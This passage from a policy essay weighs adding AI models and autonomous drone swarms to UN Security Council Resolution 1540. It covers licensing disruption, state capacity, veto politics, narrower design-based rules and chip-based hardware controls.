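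A single licence requirement imposed on one company briefly disrupted ordinary businesses in June 2026, when the American government's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that firms which had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and that government users in allied countries also lost access. Under an extended Resolution 1540, any government could cause similar disruption by revoking an authorisation or delaying one.

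Adding AI models to the resolution would make its ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons less clear. A police officer who finds a private person with a nerve-gas shell doesn't need to ask what it is for. If the ban also covered an AI model that licensed companies sold access to every day, possession would no longer suggest guilt, and courts would spend their time on the terms of licences. Governments that disliked the AI rules might also become less willing to carry out the whole resolution. No treaty settles what is lawful for AI models, as existing treaties do for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

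Many states would struggle with the extra work. UNODA's *1540er* (2026) mentions uneven capacities and limited access to technical help, particularly in developing countries. Security Council Report noted in March 2026 that 185 states had filed a first report on Resolution 1540, so eight had still not filed one after almost 22 years. At the time, the committee had no chair, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled. The United States wanted the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wanted the committee to direct them strictly.

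The new duties could lower the recorded rate of implementation. The committee's last review put that rate at 56 percent, measured by the share of boxes states had filled in. If two new kinds of weapon were added to the existing three, each with as many boxes, and states had filled in none of the new ones, the rate would drop to roughly 34 percent. States would fill in some of the new boxes quickly, because most already restrict explosives and arms exports, but few governments could test an advanced AI model.

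The extended resolution would also barely restrict states' own forces, although states have by far the most drones. An army could build an autonomous swarm of any size and use it, subject only to the laws of war. Paragraph 3 would require the army to count and guard its drones but not to reduce their number. This gap is serious if the worry is a massacre by a government, but matters less if it is terrorism. Resolution 1540 has the same gap for the nuclear powers' arsenals.

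### Nine votes and no veto

Changing the resolution requires nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. In March 2026 a Russian draft on the fighting in the Middle East got only four votes in favour, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), so it would have failed even without the United States' vote against it.

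The Council also has to decide that AI threatens international peace before it can impose duties under Chapter VII. In 2004 it could say this of NBC weapons with little argument. *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026 by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes this question as underdeveloped for AI. It also finds that the permanent members lack the consensus needed to create a new Council body on AI, and it recommends making better use of existing tools.

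*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that the permanent members disagreed at a meeting that same month. France's foreign minister wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted humans to keep control of AI but thought each state should choose its own controls. A binding duty to license AI models would conflict with both the American and the Russian position, and either country could veto it.

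Poorer countries might also object. In November, a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian text saying that AI should not become the privilege of a few states or companies. Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026) gives the vote as 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. The text is non-binding and excludes military uses, but the countries that voted for it want wider access to AI. They could see a licence requirement that kept powerful models with a few American and Chinese companies as the monopoly they had voted against.

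A rule on drones would have better prospects. On 11 September 2026 the Council issued a presidential statement on terrorism. Such statements require the agreement of all Council members. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that this one expressed concern about terrorists' increasing misuse of drones against infrastructure and public places. Even this statement was difficult to agree on. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) says it was the Council's first on terrorism in five years and followed reportedly tense talks, partly about the wording on new technology.

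Supporters could raise the idea at the committee's 2027 review. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026) calls the review an opportunity to develop recommendations for strengthening the resolution. In 2024, however, the Stimson Center judged that expansions were likely to remain "highly aspirational" and saw little hope even for small improvements in how states get help.

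### Narrower versions

Supporters could answer many of these objections by proposing a narrower extension. For swarms, it could cover only drones specially designed or modified to attack people without further human action. This would exclude farm drones, aerial displays and the guns that ships use against missiles. States have also worked with the phrase "specially designed" since 2004.

A ban on private possession would work better if it were based on a drone's design rather than the number a person owns. It is hard to think of a lawful private use for even one such drone, so the law would not need a threshold of 100, which would allow a criminal to own 99. A numerical threshold would be more useful for unarmed drones. In line with Russell's proposal, the law could require sellers to report an order for 1,000 quadcopters from a buyer with no obvious business reason for it.

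This version survives the objections about business and research. But without the number, the ban no longer depends on mass destruction and becomes a rule about terrorists' weapons, which the Council already has. Resolution 1373 of 2001 requires states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and Resolution 2370 of 2017 mentions drones and their components among those weapons. A new rule could still add to these resolutions by covering criminals and militias as well as terrorists, and by requiring states to guard their stocks.

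For AI models, the best reply is to cover only those that help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The UAE Mission to the UN has warned the Council that AI might help non-State actors get such weapons. States can cover these models without changing the resolution by listing them as related materials. Paragraph 2 does not apply to related materials, so neither the student nor the customer of a licensed service would become a criminal.

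A good list would have to describe what a model can do. Kim recalls that in 2020 the United States restricted some software for analysing maps and satellite images, partly by describing the type of neural network it used. Businesses such as ride-hailing companies thought this described a technique used everywhere. A list could instead cover models that can guide a non-expert through the difficult steps of making a pathogen, or match an expert virologist at solving laboratory problems. States could agree to forbid the publication of models above that level, much as laboratories do not publish instructions for biological weapons.

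This reply works if governments test models before developers release them. It fits the purpose of Resolution 1540 better than any other reply, and the 2027 review could recommend a common test. But it covers AI only as an aid to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It would not cover a thousand AI agents attacking hospitals' computers or a drone swarm carrying explosives.

Governments can use hardware controls to stop AI from carrying out forbidden research even when a model's weights have leaked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains that anyone attempting such research needs chips that nobody is monitoring as well as a capable model. A licence can record who holds each chip, and future chips could also report roughly where they are by measuring how long signals take to arrive.

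Hardware controls would probably miss small users. The 40 H100 chips that can hold Kimi K3 have about a twentieth of the computing power at which the new American chip rule applies to foreign data centres. To catch these users, cloud companies would have to check much smaller customers, some of whom would lie. Chip controls would also do little about drones, which can recognise people with far simpler chips. The controls could still work against large numbers of AI agents, but they would depend more on an agreement among the countries that make chips than on Resolution 1540.

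Nicolini's separate resolution is the best place for a rule on swarms. It could forbid states from giving armed autonomous drones to armed groups, require them to punish unauthorised private possession, and ask them to have sellers report suspicious bulk orders. The NBC ban would stay as it is, and the rule would not affect researchers or software companies. The draft would still need nine votes and no veto. The permanent members would keep their own drones, just as they kept their nuclear weapons under Resolution 1540 in 2004. That would be a political advantage, but critics would also consider it the draft's main fault.
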